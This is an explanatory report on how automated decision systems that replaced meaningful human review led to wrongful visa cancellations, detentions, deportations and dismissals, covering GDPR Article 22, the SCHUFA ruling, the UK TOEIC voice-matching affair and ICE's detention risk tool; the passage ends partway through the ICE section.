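# Wrongful deportations and firings after automated systems replaced human review

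## What human review is, and how it disappears from a decision

Immigration authorities and employers use software to decide, or help decide, who may stay in a country and who keeps a job. Some of this software computes a score from earlier cases. Much of it is cruder and just matches records between two databases, or triggers a letter once a count passes a threshold. Human review means that a person looks at the output and can still stop what follows from it.

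Human review can mean anything from an officer spending an afternoon on a file to someone clicking a button. In meaningful human review, the reviewer has the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. In nominal review, a person approves the decision but has too little time, information or power to change it. A decision is solely automated if it takes effect without any human judgement that could have changed it. A decision that receives only nominal review can therefore be solely automated in substance, even if an official signed it.

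The outcomes differ in severity. An immigration authority can accuse a person of breaking the rules, end their legal status, detain them, or remove them from the country. One of these does not always lead to the next, and someone can lose their status without being detained. At work, outcomes range from a warning to dismissal. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use a variant called deactivation, in which the platform closes a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, and the worker cannot earn there while it is closed.

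### The steps of a decision

A hypothetical agency wants to find foreign workers who have left the employer that sponsored their visa. It collects payroll data, and a program compares the data with the visa register and flags everyone who is no longer on their sponsor's payroll. The agency then decides whether each flagged worker has really left and what should happen. If it decides to cancel a visa, it notifies the worker by letter, the cancellation takes effect on a given date, and the worker may appeal to a tribunal. A dismissal for poor performance follows the same steps, with productivity logs instead of payroll data and a grievance hearing instead of a tribunal.

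Automation can remove the person at any of these points. When the agency collects data, a clerk might notice that a gap in the records appeared because a sponsor changed payroll companies, but an automatic transfer passes the gap along as a fact about the worker. An inspector who picks files by hand flags few people and usually has a reason for each, whereas a program flags everyone who fits the pattern. At the deciding step, an official can practise corroboration, which means checking the output against the underlying data or other evidence before acting on it, and here that would take one telephone call to the employer.

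The later steps get less attention but matter as much to the worker. An official who writes a notice has to find a reason to put in it. If the notice is instead a template that cites "non-compliance", the recipient has nothing to answer. If a change in the register itself cancels the right to work, no officer reviews the decision before it takes effect. An appeal helps little if the person who hears it consults the same flag. Where the agency has taken people out of the deciding step, the appeal is the first time a person looks at the case. By then the worker may have lost the job, the income to pay a lawyer, or the right to be in the country.

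Officials and engineers often answer such worries by saying there is a human in the loop, meaning that a system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. But this doesn't ensure that the person ever overrides the system (departs from its recommendation) or is able to.

### Four forms of removal

In the simplest case, no person reviews the system's output before it takes effect. For example, software refuses a visa application because the bank balance on the form is one dollar below the minimum.

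Human review can also disappear when a person approves long lists. For example, an officer might receive 800 names on a Friday afternoon, each marked "cancel", and press "approve all". The officer has the authority to remove any name but no time to check which ones should be removed.

Software can also narrow the reviewer's options. For example, a manager might open an employee's file and find buttons for "final warning" and "dismiss" but none for "no action". A milder version includes the third button but requires anyone who presses it to write a justification and get a superior's consent, so overruling the software might take an hour instead of the single click needed to agree with it.

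Finally, the reviewer may be unable to see or test the evidence. For example, a caseworker may see "high risk: 87" beside an applicant's name, but the company that calculated the score will not disclose what went into it. Even with plenty of time and full authority, the caseworker has only a general feeling about the applicant to weigh against the score.

These forms combine easily, and an organisation can unintentionally end up with any of them by adding cases faster than staff. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, is a separate problem. It can affect even a reviewer who has enough time, alternatives to choose from and access to the case file.

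### False positives

A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the fault whom the system flags. Even when this rate is low, most of the people flagged can be false positives.

Suppose the invented agency screens 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 have left their sponsors. The program flags 900 of them. Its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, so it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 workers who have done nothing wrong. About 85 per cent of the 5,850 names on the list are therefore false positives. The vendor could truthfully say that the program is right about 95 per cent of innocent workers, but an officer who took this to mean that 95 per cent of the people on the list had left their sponsors would be badly mistaken.

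The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many people have left their sponsors. If 20,000 of the 100,000 had, the same program would produce 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, and about 18 per cent of the list would be wrong. An agency therefore cannot work out from the false-positive rate alone what share of its flags are wrong. It has to investigate a sample of flagged people and count how many were flagged in error.

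Reviews of long lists also become cursory because careful review takes so long. One officer who spends ten minutes on each of 5,850 names needs 975 hours, or about 24 working weeks. The officer can finish in a day by spending five seconds on each name, but then the thousands of wrong flags go through.

### What European and US law require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a general "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Deportations and firings both have such effects. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an EU advisory body, lists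 refusal of entry to a country, denial of citizenship and cancellation of a contract as legal effects, and denial of a job opportunity as an effect that could be similarly significant.

The rule protects people whether or not they invoke it, even though it is worded as a "right". The Working Party read it as a general prohibition, and the EU's highest court has since agreed.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An employer would most naturally rely on the contract exception, and an immigration authority on legal authorisation. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of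 view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

The Working Party interpreted "necessary" strictly, saying that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Yet it also gave the example of a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. High volume can therefore excuse having no reviewer, and it also reduces reviewers to approving lists.

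The regulators were firmer on what counts as human involvement. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the Working Party's example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The passage sets no minimum time per case, though an officer who spends five seconds on each could hardly claim to have considered all the data. The Dutch data protection authority applied the same test when, according to the legal-commentary site Mondaq, it fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations, a decision Uber has appealed.

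Where an exception applies, human review comes after the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, notes that a solely automated system needs human intervention only case by case, as a safeguard for the person affected. The reviewer must be able to change the decision. But a person who does not know that software made the decision, or does not ask for a review, does not get one.

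An obvious way around the rule is to say the software's output is only advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

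The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA computed the score by automated profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score is itself the automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in this way.

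The Court of Justice of the European Union also reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, and the bank generally could not explain a score without knowing how it was calculated. The caseworker with the unexplained 87 is in the same position as the bank. The Court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must itself guarantee at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a way to challenge the result. This matters for public authorities because Article 22 spells out these rights only for decisions based on contract or consent.

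The ruling's reach beyond credit is less certain. The argument about the gap depends on there being three parties, whereas an agency that computes its own scores already holds the missing information. The reasoning about a score's determining role seems to carry over, but it must be reconciled with the Working Party's view that a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews a recommendation and takes account of other factors. The two are compatible if one asks how often reviewers depart from the score, and on what grounds. An agency whose officers almost never override the score would have trouble showing that they decide anything. British law has moved towards a similar inquiry. According to the unofficial text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

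The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, and the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer take the form of a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working note from April, keeps that form but loosens the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception. The exception would apply even if a person could also have made the decision, so an employer could rely on it when a manager was available. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will wait until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

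In the United States, the older idea is due process. Under the Constitution, the government may not take away a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which at its core means telling the person the grounds and giving them a real chance to answer. This requirement binds public bodies, such as an immigration agency or a public school district, but not private employers.

### Two cases outside the subject

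Before the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in 2025, an administrative judge had heard his case, agreed that he had a credible fear of torture there, and barred his removal to that country. He was working in Maryland one week and in a Salvadoran prison the next, and a government lawyer admitted in court that the deportation was a mistake. In KIOS's radio report *Kilmar Abrego Garcia becomes symbol of mistaken deportations*, lawyers and advocates link such mistakes to the speed and scale of deportations, and nobody blames an algorithm. Dara Lind of the American Immigration Council, speaking of these errors in general, says they happen when parts of the system communicate badly or move too fast.

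The same report describes a case in which the communication failure is easier to trace. A federal judge in Utah ordered a stay of Federico Reyes Vasquez's removal, but officials deported him to Mexico anyway, four days after detaining him. According to the court's order, the government said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had learned of the stay but that its removals division had not. A spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security nevertheless told reporters that "there was no mistake", saying the order had reached the agency only after the removal. Wrongful deportations like this can be as serious as those caused by a faulty database match, but a better check on software would not have prevented this one.

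The other confusion is between a dismissal that software decides and one that managers decide because software can do the job. *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports a case of the second kind from Hangzhou. A quality-assurance worker named Zhou checked the output of language models until an AI system took over the task. His company then demoted him with a 40 per cent pay cut, and when he refused the new post it dismissed him, citing staff reductions due to AI. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found the dismissal illegal because the company had not shown that it faced business difficulties or that continuing the contract had become impossible. The dispute was about whether automation is a lawful reason to end a contract, and the company did not claim that a program had judged Zhou's work inadequate.

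## Students accused of cheating by voice-recognition software in the United Kingdom

On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of cheating at two English-language test centres. The centres offered the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), one of several tests that foreign students could use to prove their English to the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration. Whole rooms of candidates stepped aside while better English speakers took the test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. In the following months the Home Office cancelled the visas of people who had taken the test at many other centres as well, because voice-recognition software had found the same voice on test recordings filed under different names.

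The cheating was real. *DK and RK* (2022), a ruling by the Upper Tribunal, which hears second-level immigration appeals, describes the evidence from two criminal trials. A guaranteed pass cost £500, about three times the official fee, and the proxies who sat the exams for candidates earned £50 an exam. At Universal Training Centre in Watford, which *Panorama* had filmed, a spreadsheet showed a second name in brackets beside 145 of 795 tests and included entries for "pilot fees", "pilot" meaning a proxy. A defendant in the trial over New London College had kept a schedule of "Reps", short for replacements. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that the courts had convicted 25 people by May 2019.

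The marks also suggested widespread cheating. About 92 per cent of the people later accused of using a proxy had scored as fluent speakers, while candidates who passed the checks had a normal spread of marks. The Upper Tribunal gave little weight to a comparison with another company's test, since the two groups of candidates might have differed in ability. A former officer of the National Union of Students (NUS) told MPs that there had been widespread administrative error, not widespread fraud, which is hard to reconcile with the trial evidence. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had probably happened on a large scale. It is less clear whether the checks identified the right people.

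### How the voice matching worked

TOEIC belonged to Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit company. After the broadcast, the Home Office asked ETS to check its own tests, so the company whose security had failed also decided who had cheated. ETS had recordings of the speaking tests but had never used voice recognition on TOEIC. It had piloted the technology on another ETS exam, the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), and had planned to establish it there first.

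The software compared the test recordings with one another by measuring resonances of the vocal tract, which depend on the shape of the throat and mouth. It flagged recordings that were similar enough to come from one speaker. If a proxy sat the test for three students, the same voice would appear under three names, and the software would flag all three recordings. An honest candidate's recording should match nobody else's, unless another candidate sounds very similar.

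A voice match shows, at best, that the same voice appears in more than one recording. To conclude that a particular student cheated, the Home Office also needed to know that the recording under the student's name came from that student's own test session. If somebody attached the wrong file to the name, or replaced the file, the software could match the voice correctly and the Home Office could still accuse an innocent person. Better voice recognition would not prevent this, because the error is in how the recording was labelled.

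ETS checked 66,471 tests, 58,458 of them taken in the UK and the rest overseas. The software flagged 58,464 of the worldwide total, or 88 per cent. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged case independently. They upheld 33,735 flags and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729.

ETS then reclassified some results to fit the pattern at each test centre, so a candidate's result could change because of other people's results at the same centre. The National Audit Office found 462 more invalid results in the ETS lists than the listeners had confirmed, and the Home Office could not say how many results ETS had reclassified.

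ETS classed a result as "invalid" if it believed it had clear evidence of a proxy test-taker, and as "questionable" if the evidence was less conclusive, for example because the software and listeners disagreed or because the centre had many invalid results. The APPG on TOEIC (2019), an informal all-party group of MPs formed to represent the accused students, puts the UK totals at 33,725 invalid and 22,694 questionable. The National Audit Office counts 33,663 and 22,476, with 2,222 results released as valid. On either count, ETS cast doubt on about 97 per cent of the UK tests.

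Human listeners often overruled the software, but it is less clear how well they listened. The Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of Nawaz) v Secretary of State* (2017) summarises what experts could learn about them. They typically had two or three days' training, followed by mentoring, from trainers who might have had no university education in phonetics. A forensic specialist would normally have a master's degree and a year or two of supervised practice. The listeners also left no visible notes, so nobody could later check why they had accepted a particular match. Nor could they tell by listening whether a file was labelled with the right person's name.

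### What the Home Office checked

ETS sent its first results on 24 and 28 March 2014, and the Home Office then began acting against people on the lists. For two years it revoked visas without any expert assurance that the method worked. In June 2014 five officials, none of them an expert in voice recognition, visited ETS in New Jersey for a day, where they asked about the process and listened to some recordings. The Home Office later said that the visit did not require an expert because its purpose was to understand the process, but without one the group had nobody who could notice a technical mistake by ETS.

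In August 2014 the Home Office consulted experts at a confidential meeting. Peter French, a professor of forensic speech science who attended, told the APPG on TOEIC that officials asked whether ETS's evidence would stand up in court. The experts raised a long list of technical questions for ETS, but French never received the answers and heard nothing more from the Home Office until February 2016. The MPs concluded that officials had knowingly used suspect evidence against students. That goes a little further than French's account, which was that the meeting concerned prosecuting the proxy test-takers, and prosecution requires a higher standard of proof. But any official who doubted the evidence against the proxies had reason to doubt the evidence against their supposed customers too. In 2019 the Home Office's most senior civil servant told Parliament that the department should have taken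 independent advice in 2014.

Officials used a spreadsheet called the Look-up Tool to find the people on the lists in Home Office records, matching them by name, date of birth and nationality. By February 2016 they had found 51,000 potential matches. Further casework reduced these to about 42,000, of which the Home Office confirmed 16,000. Caseworkers made the decisions, and they could check that an "invalid" entry belonged to the right person. But they had no independent way to check ETS's conclusion that this person had used a proxy.

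Some checks on the results required no knowledge of acoustics. The National Audit Office found 100 people with "invalid" speaking tests whose scores were below the level required for study, although a fluent speaker paid to sit the test would be expected to score higher. Around 6,000 people appeared in the data as UK nationals. The Home Office replied that some visas required only low scores and that the nationality errors might have come from candidates, test centres or a default setting in the software. These explanations may be correct, but the Home Office had not investigated the low marks. It acknowledged that a definitive answer would have required a manual review of case files.

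Joy Elliott-Bowman, who had handled the affair for the NUS, told the MPs that 104 universities and colleges also received lists, which did not distinguish invalid from questionable results. Most withdrew every student named because they feared losing their licences to sponsor foreign students. A student without a sponsor no longer had the right to stay, whatever the test result. The Home Office has insisted that it took no action against "questionable" students without first offering a new test and an interview. That could be technically true if it acted on the withdrawal rather than the test, but the student would have lost the right to stay either way.

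Mohammad Mohibullah's case shows how hard it was for students to find out what they were accused of. In the summer of 2014, on the day of his final exam, his university told him it had dropped him from the course. The Home Office first wrote to him in December, in a letter that did not mention TOEIC. Officials later told him his test result was invalid, and in December 2018 they told him it was questionable.

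### Visa action, detention and removal

The National Audit Office counted what had happened by March 2019 to people with a TOEIC flag on their immigration record.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Some form of Home Office action, such as refusal or removal | 25,115 |
| Detention | No count |
| Voluntary departure | 7,206 |
| Forced removal | 2,468 |
| Refusal of entry at the border | 391 |
| Departure from the UK, in total | At least 11,356 |

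The first row includes people with questionable results, and in some cases the Home Office had acted for unrelated reasons. The three kinds of departure add up to 10,065, which leaves about 1,300 people in the total. The table does not show how they left. The departure figures cover only the 16,000 confirmed matches, so more people may have left.

Nobody seems to have published a total for the number of students detained, and the only evidence is testimony. Elliott-Bowman said she spent most weekends in the summer of 2014 trying to get students out of detention centres. A lawyer who had represented accused students spoke of dawn raids, and a student-affairs body told the National Audit Office that several students had been held at the border.

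The term "voluntary departure" can also mislead. The Home Office wrote to everyone with an invalid test saying that their visa had expired and they had to leave immediately. Someone who obeyed that letter left without an escort, but hardly by free choice. Press accounts, however, have tended to overstate the compulsion. *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022), an article by the immigration-law information service EIN, repeats a BBC summary saying that at least 7,200 people "were forced to leave", in addition to 2,500 deportations. The National Audit Office counts those 7,200 people as voluntary departures.

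### The dispute over error rates

In 2015 the NUS commissioned a review from Philip Harrison, a forensic speech consultant. According to the National Audit Office, the review found that the software could have made errors in up to 20 per cent of cases and the human listeners in up to 30 per cent. Harrison thought that the general approach was reasonable, but that it had almost certainly produced false positives and nobody could tell how many without more technical information from ETS.

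The Home Office commissioned French in 2016 to respond. He used the pilot on the TOEFL exam, where the software had an error rate of about 2 per cent, as his starting point. He estimated that if that rate also applied to TOEIC, the rate of false positives after the human checks would be "very substantially less than 1%". The listeners had strict criteria, potentially more speech to work with, and could consider features the software ignored, such as accent and grammar. He expected that many more cheats had escaped detection than honest candidates had been wrongly accused.

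Harrison's figures are for separate steps and French's is for the whole process, so the estimates are closer than they look. Suppose the software wrongly matches 20 per cent of honest candidates and each of the two listeners wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the false matches. If their errors are independent, the whole process will wrongly identify 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent, of honest candidates as cheats.

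Independence is a generous assumption, though, because two candidates with the same accent and similar voices might confuse both the software and the listeners. If the listeners always agreed, the combined rate would be 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 per cent. If they accepted every false match the software produced, it would still be 20 per cent. The rate therefore depends heavily on how good the listeners were at rejecting false matches. Neither expert had data on that, knew which software ETS had used, or had access to many recordings.

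French's starting point is also uncertain. Harrison warned that voice software makes more mistakes when recordings differ in quality or language from those used to calibrate it. French replied that he would still expect very few false positives if the TOEIC recordings were somewhat shorter and poorer than the TOEFL ones. But the listeners had at least some doubt about 42 per cent of the software's flags. Either they were extremely cautious, as French believed, or the software did much worse on TOEIC than in the pilot. ETS ran no pilot or control group for TOEIC that could determine which explanation was correct.

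In *DK and RK* the Upper Tribunal accepted a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, or possibly 3, and saw no proper basis for a higher one. It attributed the 1 per cent to Harrison and the 3 per cent to French, although the 2017 judgment in *Nawaz* quotes French's report for the reasoning behind the lower figure. French told the APPG on TOEIC that his estimate held only "if the results that ETS had given the Home Office were correct", and that even a 1 per cent error rate could not show that a particular person had cheated, because that person might be the one in a hundred.

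### The figure of 7,000 wrongful deportations

Press reports have claimed that Britain wrongly deported about 7,000 students. By February 2017 the Home Office had made more than 35,000 decisions to revoke or shorten visas or remove people in cases linked to ETS, and 7,000 is 20 per cent of 35,000.

The figure of 7,000 wrongful deportations, calculated as 20 per cent of 35,000, is unsound. The 20 per cent is an upper figure for the software's errors before anyone listened to the recordings, but the Home Office acted on results that people had also checked. The 35,000 are decisions about people's status, and not all of them led to departure, let alone deportation. Officials had forcibly removed 2,468 people by March 2019, so they cannot have wrongly deported 7,000, even if everyone removed was innocent.

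Applying the rates to the right group, of 2,468 people, gives much smaller numbers: about 25 people at 1 per cent, 74 at 3 per cent and 494 at the full 20 per cent. These figures are illustrations, based on the assumptions that the error rate equals the share of accusations that were wrong and that innocent people were as likely as cheats to face forced removal. They also leave out anyone whose name ETS attached to the wrong recording, a kind of mistake for which nobody has produced a rate.

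If the accusation itself counts as the harm, the same rates give a higher number of people harmed. One per cent of about 35,000 cases is 350, the figure the National Audit Office gives for French's estimate. Many of those people could have lost a visa, a degree or a job without being detained.

### Whose voice was on the recording

French told the MPs that he had compared voices in ten court cases, and that in at least eight the voice on the recording was not the student's. This fits both sides' accounts. The recording should contain a proxy's voice if the student used one, and also if ETS or a test centre attached a proxy's recording to an honest student's name.

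Reliable information about when and where each recording was made could have shown which of the two possibilities was true. Peter Sommer, a digital forensics expert instructed by the students' lawyers, found that the files no longer contained this information. ETS had converted them for the software, and the only remaining dates showed when the files were last copied. Elliott-Bowman said that students received three or four different numbers while booking and sitting one test. Two of the students who testified to the MPs said that the Home Office's data placed their tests in Leicester, a city neither had visited, and that they had evidence of sitting them in London.

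The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded that candidates' recordings had been mixed up. A Home Office analyst explained that the system generated a unique number when a candidate logged in, which could be checked against the run of numbers for the session. The tribunal also reasoned that a corrupt centre would take care to credit the false tests to its paying customers. Substituting a recording after an honest test would take technical skill and effort, and only the candidate had an obvious reason to pay for it. The tribunal added that ETS, which administered 50 million tests a year, could not have kept its reputation if it regularly confused candidates. Sommer accepted that accidental errors were very unlikely and that a candidate would have noticed someone else controlling the computer.

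These are good reasons to doubt that mix-ups were common, but weaker grounds for ruling out a case like Bernita Basnet's. Basnet, a candidate from Nepal, gave evidence in the New London College trial. She spoke good English and did not need help, but a woman sat down beside her and insisted on doing the test for her, despite her protests. A recording from that test would have had a proxy's voice under Basnet's name, and neither the software nor a listener could have detected that she objected. The tribunal thought it highly unlikely that a centre would attribute a proxy's test to someone outside the scheme, yet its own account of the trials includes an unwilling candidate. Her story would not, however, help a student who claims to have noticed nothing unusual.

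The BBC's *Newsnight* added to the doubts about ETS in February 2022, between the tribunal's hearings and its ruling. EIN reports that current and former ETS staff had told the Home Office that they found organised cheating almost two years before *Panorama* did, and that managers worried about fee income had blocked efforts to close some centres. Investigators had also heard eyewitness testimony about "remote testing", a way of faking tests that lawyers believe undermines ETS's evidence. These accounts weaken the argument that ETS would have been careful in order to protect its reputation, though they don't prove that it mislabelled a recording.

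### Appeals and court rulings

At first, many students could appeal only after leaving the country. Earlier rulings, referred to in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Muhammad Shehzad and Another*, allowed this and held that judicial review was not normally available. Evidence was also scarce. Elliott-Bowman thought that perhaps five of the about 300 students the National Union of Students was trying to support obtained their recordings in the first eight to ten months.

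Parliament then narrowed the ordinary right of appeal. From April 2015, foreign students could appeal an immigration decision only if they had applied before 20 October 2014. Others could seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the Home Office could reasonably have reached its decision. They could also make a human-rights claim and appeal if the Home Office refused it. In December 2017, after thousands of people had left the country, the courts held that appeals from abroad gave too little protection because a fair hearing in these cases required oral evidence.

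The students' best-known victory was the Upper Tribunal's 2016 decision in *SM and Qadir*. The Home Office had to meet two burdens of proof. It narrowly met the first by producing enough evidence to require an answer from the two appellants. It then had to persuade the tribunal that cheating was more likely than not, and failed because its evidence had "multiple frailties" and the appellants gave convincing evidence of their own. The Home Office's main witnesses were two civil servants who had no expertise in voice recognition and relied on what ETS had told them.

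French's report helped the Home Office a good deal in later cases. In January 2017 the High Court accepted that it supported ETS's assessment, though the Home Office's representatives conceded that neither the report nor the assessment could prove on its own that a person had cheated. A few months later, in *Nawaz*, the Upper Tribunal held that an "invalid" result verified by human listeners was an adequate basis for the Home Office's decision. Because the case was a judicial review, the judge did not decide whether Mohd Nawaz had cheated and saw no reason to hear his oral evidence. Nawaz's good English would not have proved his innocence, because a fluent person may still have reasons to cheat. The judge also noted that the Home Office had offered Nawaz the recordings so that he could have them analysed.

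In *DK and RK*, the tribunal went further, examining the evidence in detail and deciding whether two Indian nationals had cheated. It called the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" and expressly departed from the narrow margin found in 2016. The Home Office still had to prove dishonesty, but a student who answered the voice evidence only by asserting their honesty was now very unlikely to win.

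The tribunal disbelieved both appellants, whose own accounts weakened their cases. DK was vague about where he had taken his test and recalled ten or twelve candidates at a session that, according to the records, had 27. RK's speaking score in May 2012 was too low for her visa. Someone took a second test in her name in June, and the Home Office received the better result, but she denied knowing anything about it.

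In its reasoning about students in general, the tribunal argued that where fraud is widespread, an accusation against an individual is more plausible and needs less support. This is sound if there is independent evidence of fraud at the student's own test centre, as the trials provided for the two centres in this case. *Panorama* had filmed two of 96 test centres. If the main evidence of widespread fraud at a centre is ETS's voice matching, using the centre's record to support a match counts much of the same evidence twice.

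In May 2022 the Court of Appeal also sided with the Home Office, according to the New Law Journal (2022). The court overturned an Upper Tribunal decision that had allowed a Bangladeshi woman's appeal because a lower judge had not engaged with the MPs' report.

Appeal success rates are a limited measure of innocence. By March 2019, people whose TOEIC tests had been flagged had won 3,714 first-level appeals and the Home Office had won 5,563. Most were human-rights appeals, which a person might win because of a British spouse or child. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only its first 385 defeats. The appellant had been proven innocent in 17 per cent of these, or about 65 cases, and cheating had not been proven in another 57 per cent. The figure of 65 is a minimum for this early group of appellants, and it excludes people who could not afford to appeal.

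### Redress by 2026

In 2019, the APPG on TOEIC recommended that everyone who had lost a visa over the accusation be allowed to take a new test and, if they passed, regain their former status free of charge. It also called for financial help for students who had lost their fees. The Home Office recovered £1.6 million of the estimated £21 million it had spent on the affair through a 2018 settlement with ETS's European subsidiary.

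After *DK and RK*, the Home Office told Parliament it saw no need for a major change of approach. It said changes since 2019 had already brought significant redress, including permission to stay for many people whom it might otherwise have refused. By October 2026 there was no sign of a general scheme for retests or compensation, so people have had to clear their names case by case.

Even students who win in court may be unable to resume their studies. Mohibullah won a judicial review in December 2016 and received 41 days to find a new sponsor. He applied to more than 20 institutions without success. Universities regarded his immigration history as a risk to their licences, and one withdrew an offer because it counted the years when he had been unable to study against the limit on his time as a student.

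In November 2024 a first-level judge allowed another accused person's human-rights appeal, and the Home Office challenged that decision before the Upper Tribunal. In a separate appeal, the Home Office had argued that, under *DK and RK*, a student whose voice is not on the recording can only claim that the files were mixed up, and that this defence is bound to fail. The Upper Tribunal noted that the department's representative accepted that this argument mischaracterised the ruling.

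## The US detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2013, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether someone waits for the outcome of a deportation case in custody or at home. They were better able to check their tool than the Home Office caseworkers who could not test a voice match. They could question the person they had arrested, read the criminal record and override the tool. In 2015 the tool stopped recommending release on bond, money that the person loses by failing to appear in court. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release at all.

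The harm in this case is detention, not deportation. ICE decides whether to detain someone at the start of a case, before an immigration judge has ruled on whether the person must leave, and a detained person may still win the right to stay. But detention can make winning harder, partly because it is difficult to find a lawyer from inside. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) cites a study of 1.2 million deportation cases in which 14 per cent of detained people had a lawyer, compared with 66 per cent of those who were free. Among detained people, 21 per cent of those with a lawyer succeeded, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Some of that gap may be because lawyers take the stronger cases.

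### How the tool reaches a recommendation

US law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE may keep others in custody, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond but with conditions. Under the regulations, a person seeking release has to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and are likely to attend future hearings.

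*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a report on the New York field office by the same two researchers, describes the tool's four parts. First, the officer records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The program then uses immigration and criminal records to work out whether detention is mandatory. If it is, the tool recommends detention whatever the risk.

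The third part scores danger to the public based on how many offences the person has, how serious they were and how recent. Much of this information comes from an FBI database. The fourth part scores the risk that the person will abscond, mostly from their answers in an interview. The original factors included length of residence, family, a stable address, permission to work and having a lawyer. The program converts each score into a low, medium or high rating and looks up the recommendation for that pair of ratings.

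For example, a person with no record beyond a minor traffic offence would normally rate low for danger. If they also had a conviction for illegal entry, and both offences were in the past five years, the rating would be medium. The original rules recommended release for people who rated low on both scales, and referred many people rated medium to a supervisor without recommending release or detention. The other two possible outputs were detention with a suggested bond and detention without bond.

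The officer then agrees or disagrees with the tool's recommendation, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision. On paper, both can override the tool. ICE normally does all this within 48 hours of the arrest.

In 2014, Evans and Koulish asked for documents on the tool's method, and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had none. They sued and reached a settlement in January 2017. The department eventually released the scoring rules, but nothing that showed where the risk factors or their weights had come from. The documents also showed that the tool mistakenly put people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders in the mandatory-detention category. Evans and Koulish say Congress had left those charges out of that category. ICE then told these people in its paperwork that they could not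 ask a judge to review their detention.

### The end of bond and release recommendations

ICE could make the tool stricter without changing the list of outputs by raising the points for a factor, reclassifying a crime as more serious, or lowering the score at which a person moved from low to medium. In February 2015 it made several such changes to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities, which focused on people with criminal records and recent arrivals. The date of entry became the main measure of flight risk, so a recent arrival could no longer rate low even with close family in the country. The danger rating for drug possession rose from low to medium. The same revision removed the bond recommendation.

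In *Declaration of David Hausman*, written for a lawsuit against the New York office, Hausman (2020) used ICE records to date the changes. Hausman was then a doctoral student in political science and had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019. He found that the tool last recommended bond in New York on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release there on 5 June 2017.

The next table sets the tool's recommendations, as counted by Koulish and Evans, beside the final decisions counted by Hausman.

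| Year | Tool: detain | Tool: bond | Tool: release | Tool: supervisor decides | Final: detained without bond | Final: bond | Final: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,576 | 1,341 | 61 | 1,181 | 3,087 | 1,112 | 960 |
| 2014 | 2,082 | 580 | 292 | 966 | 2,336 | 559 | 1,025 |
| 2015 | 1,439 | 26 | 80 | 381 | 1,765 | 45 | 116 |
| 2016 | 1,100 | 0 | 83 | 341 | 1,439 | 1 | 84 |
| 2017 | 2,365 | 0 | 148 | 456 | 2,894 | 4 | 71 |
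| 2018 | 2,848 | 0 | 0 | 440 | 3,242 | 1 | 45 |

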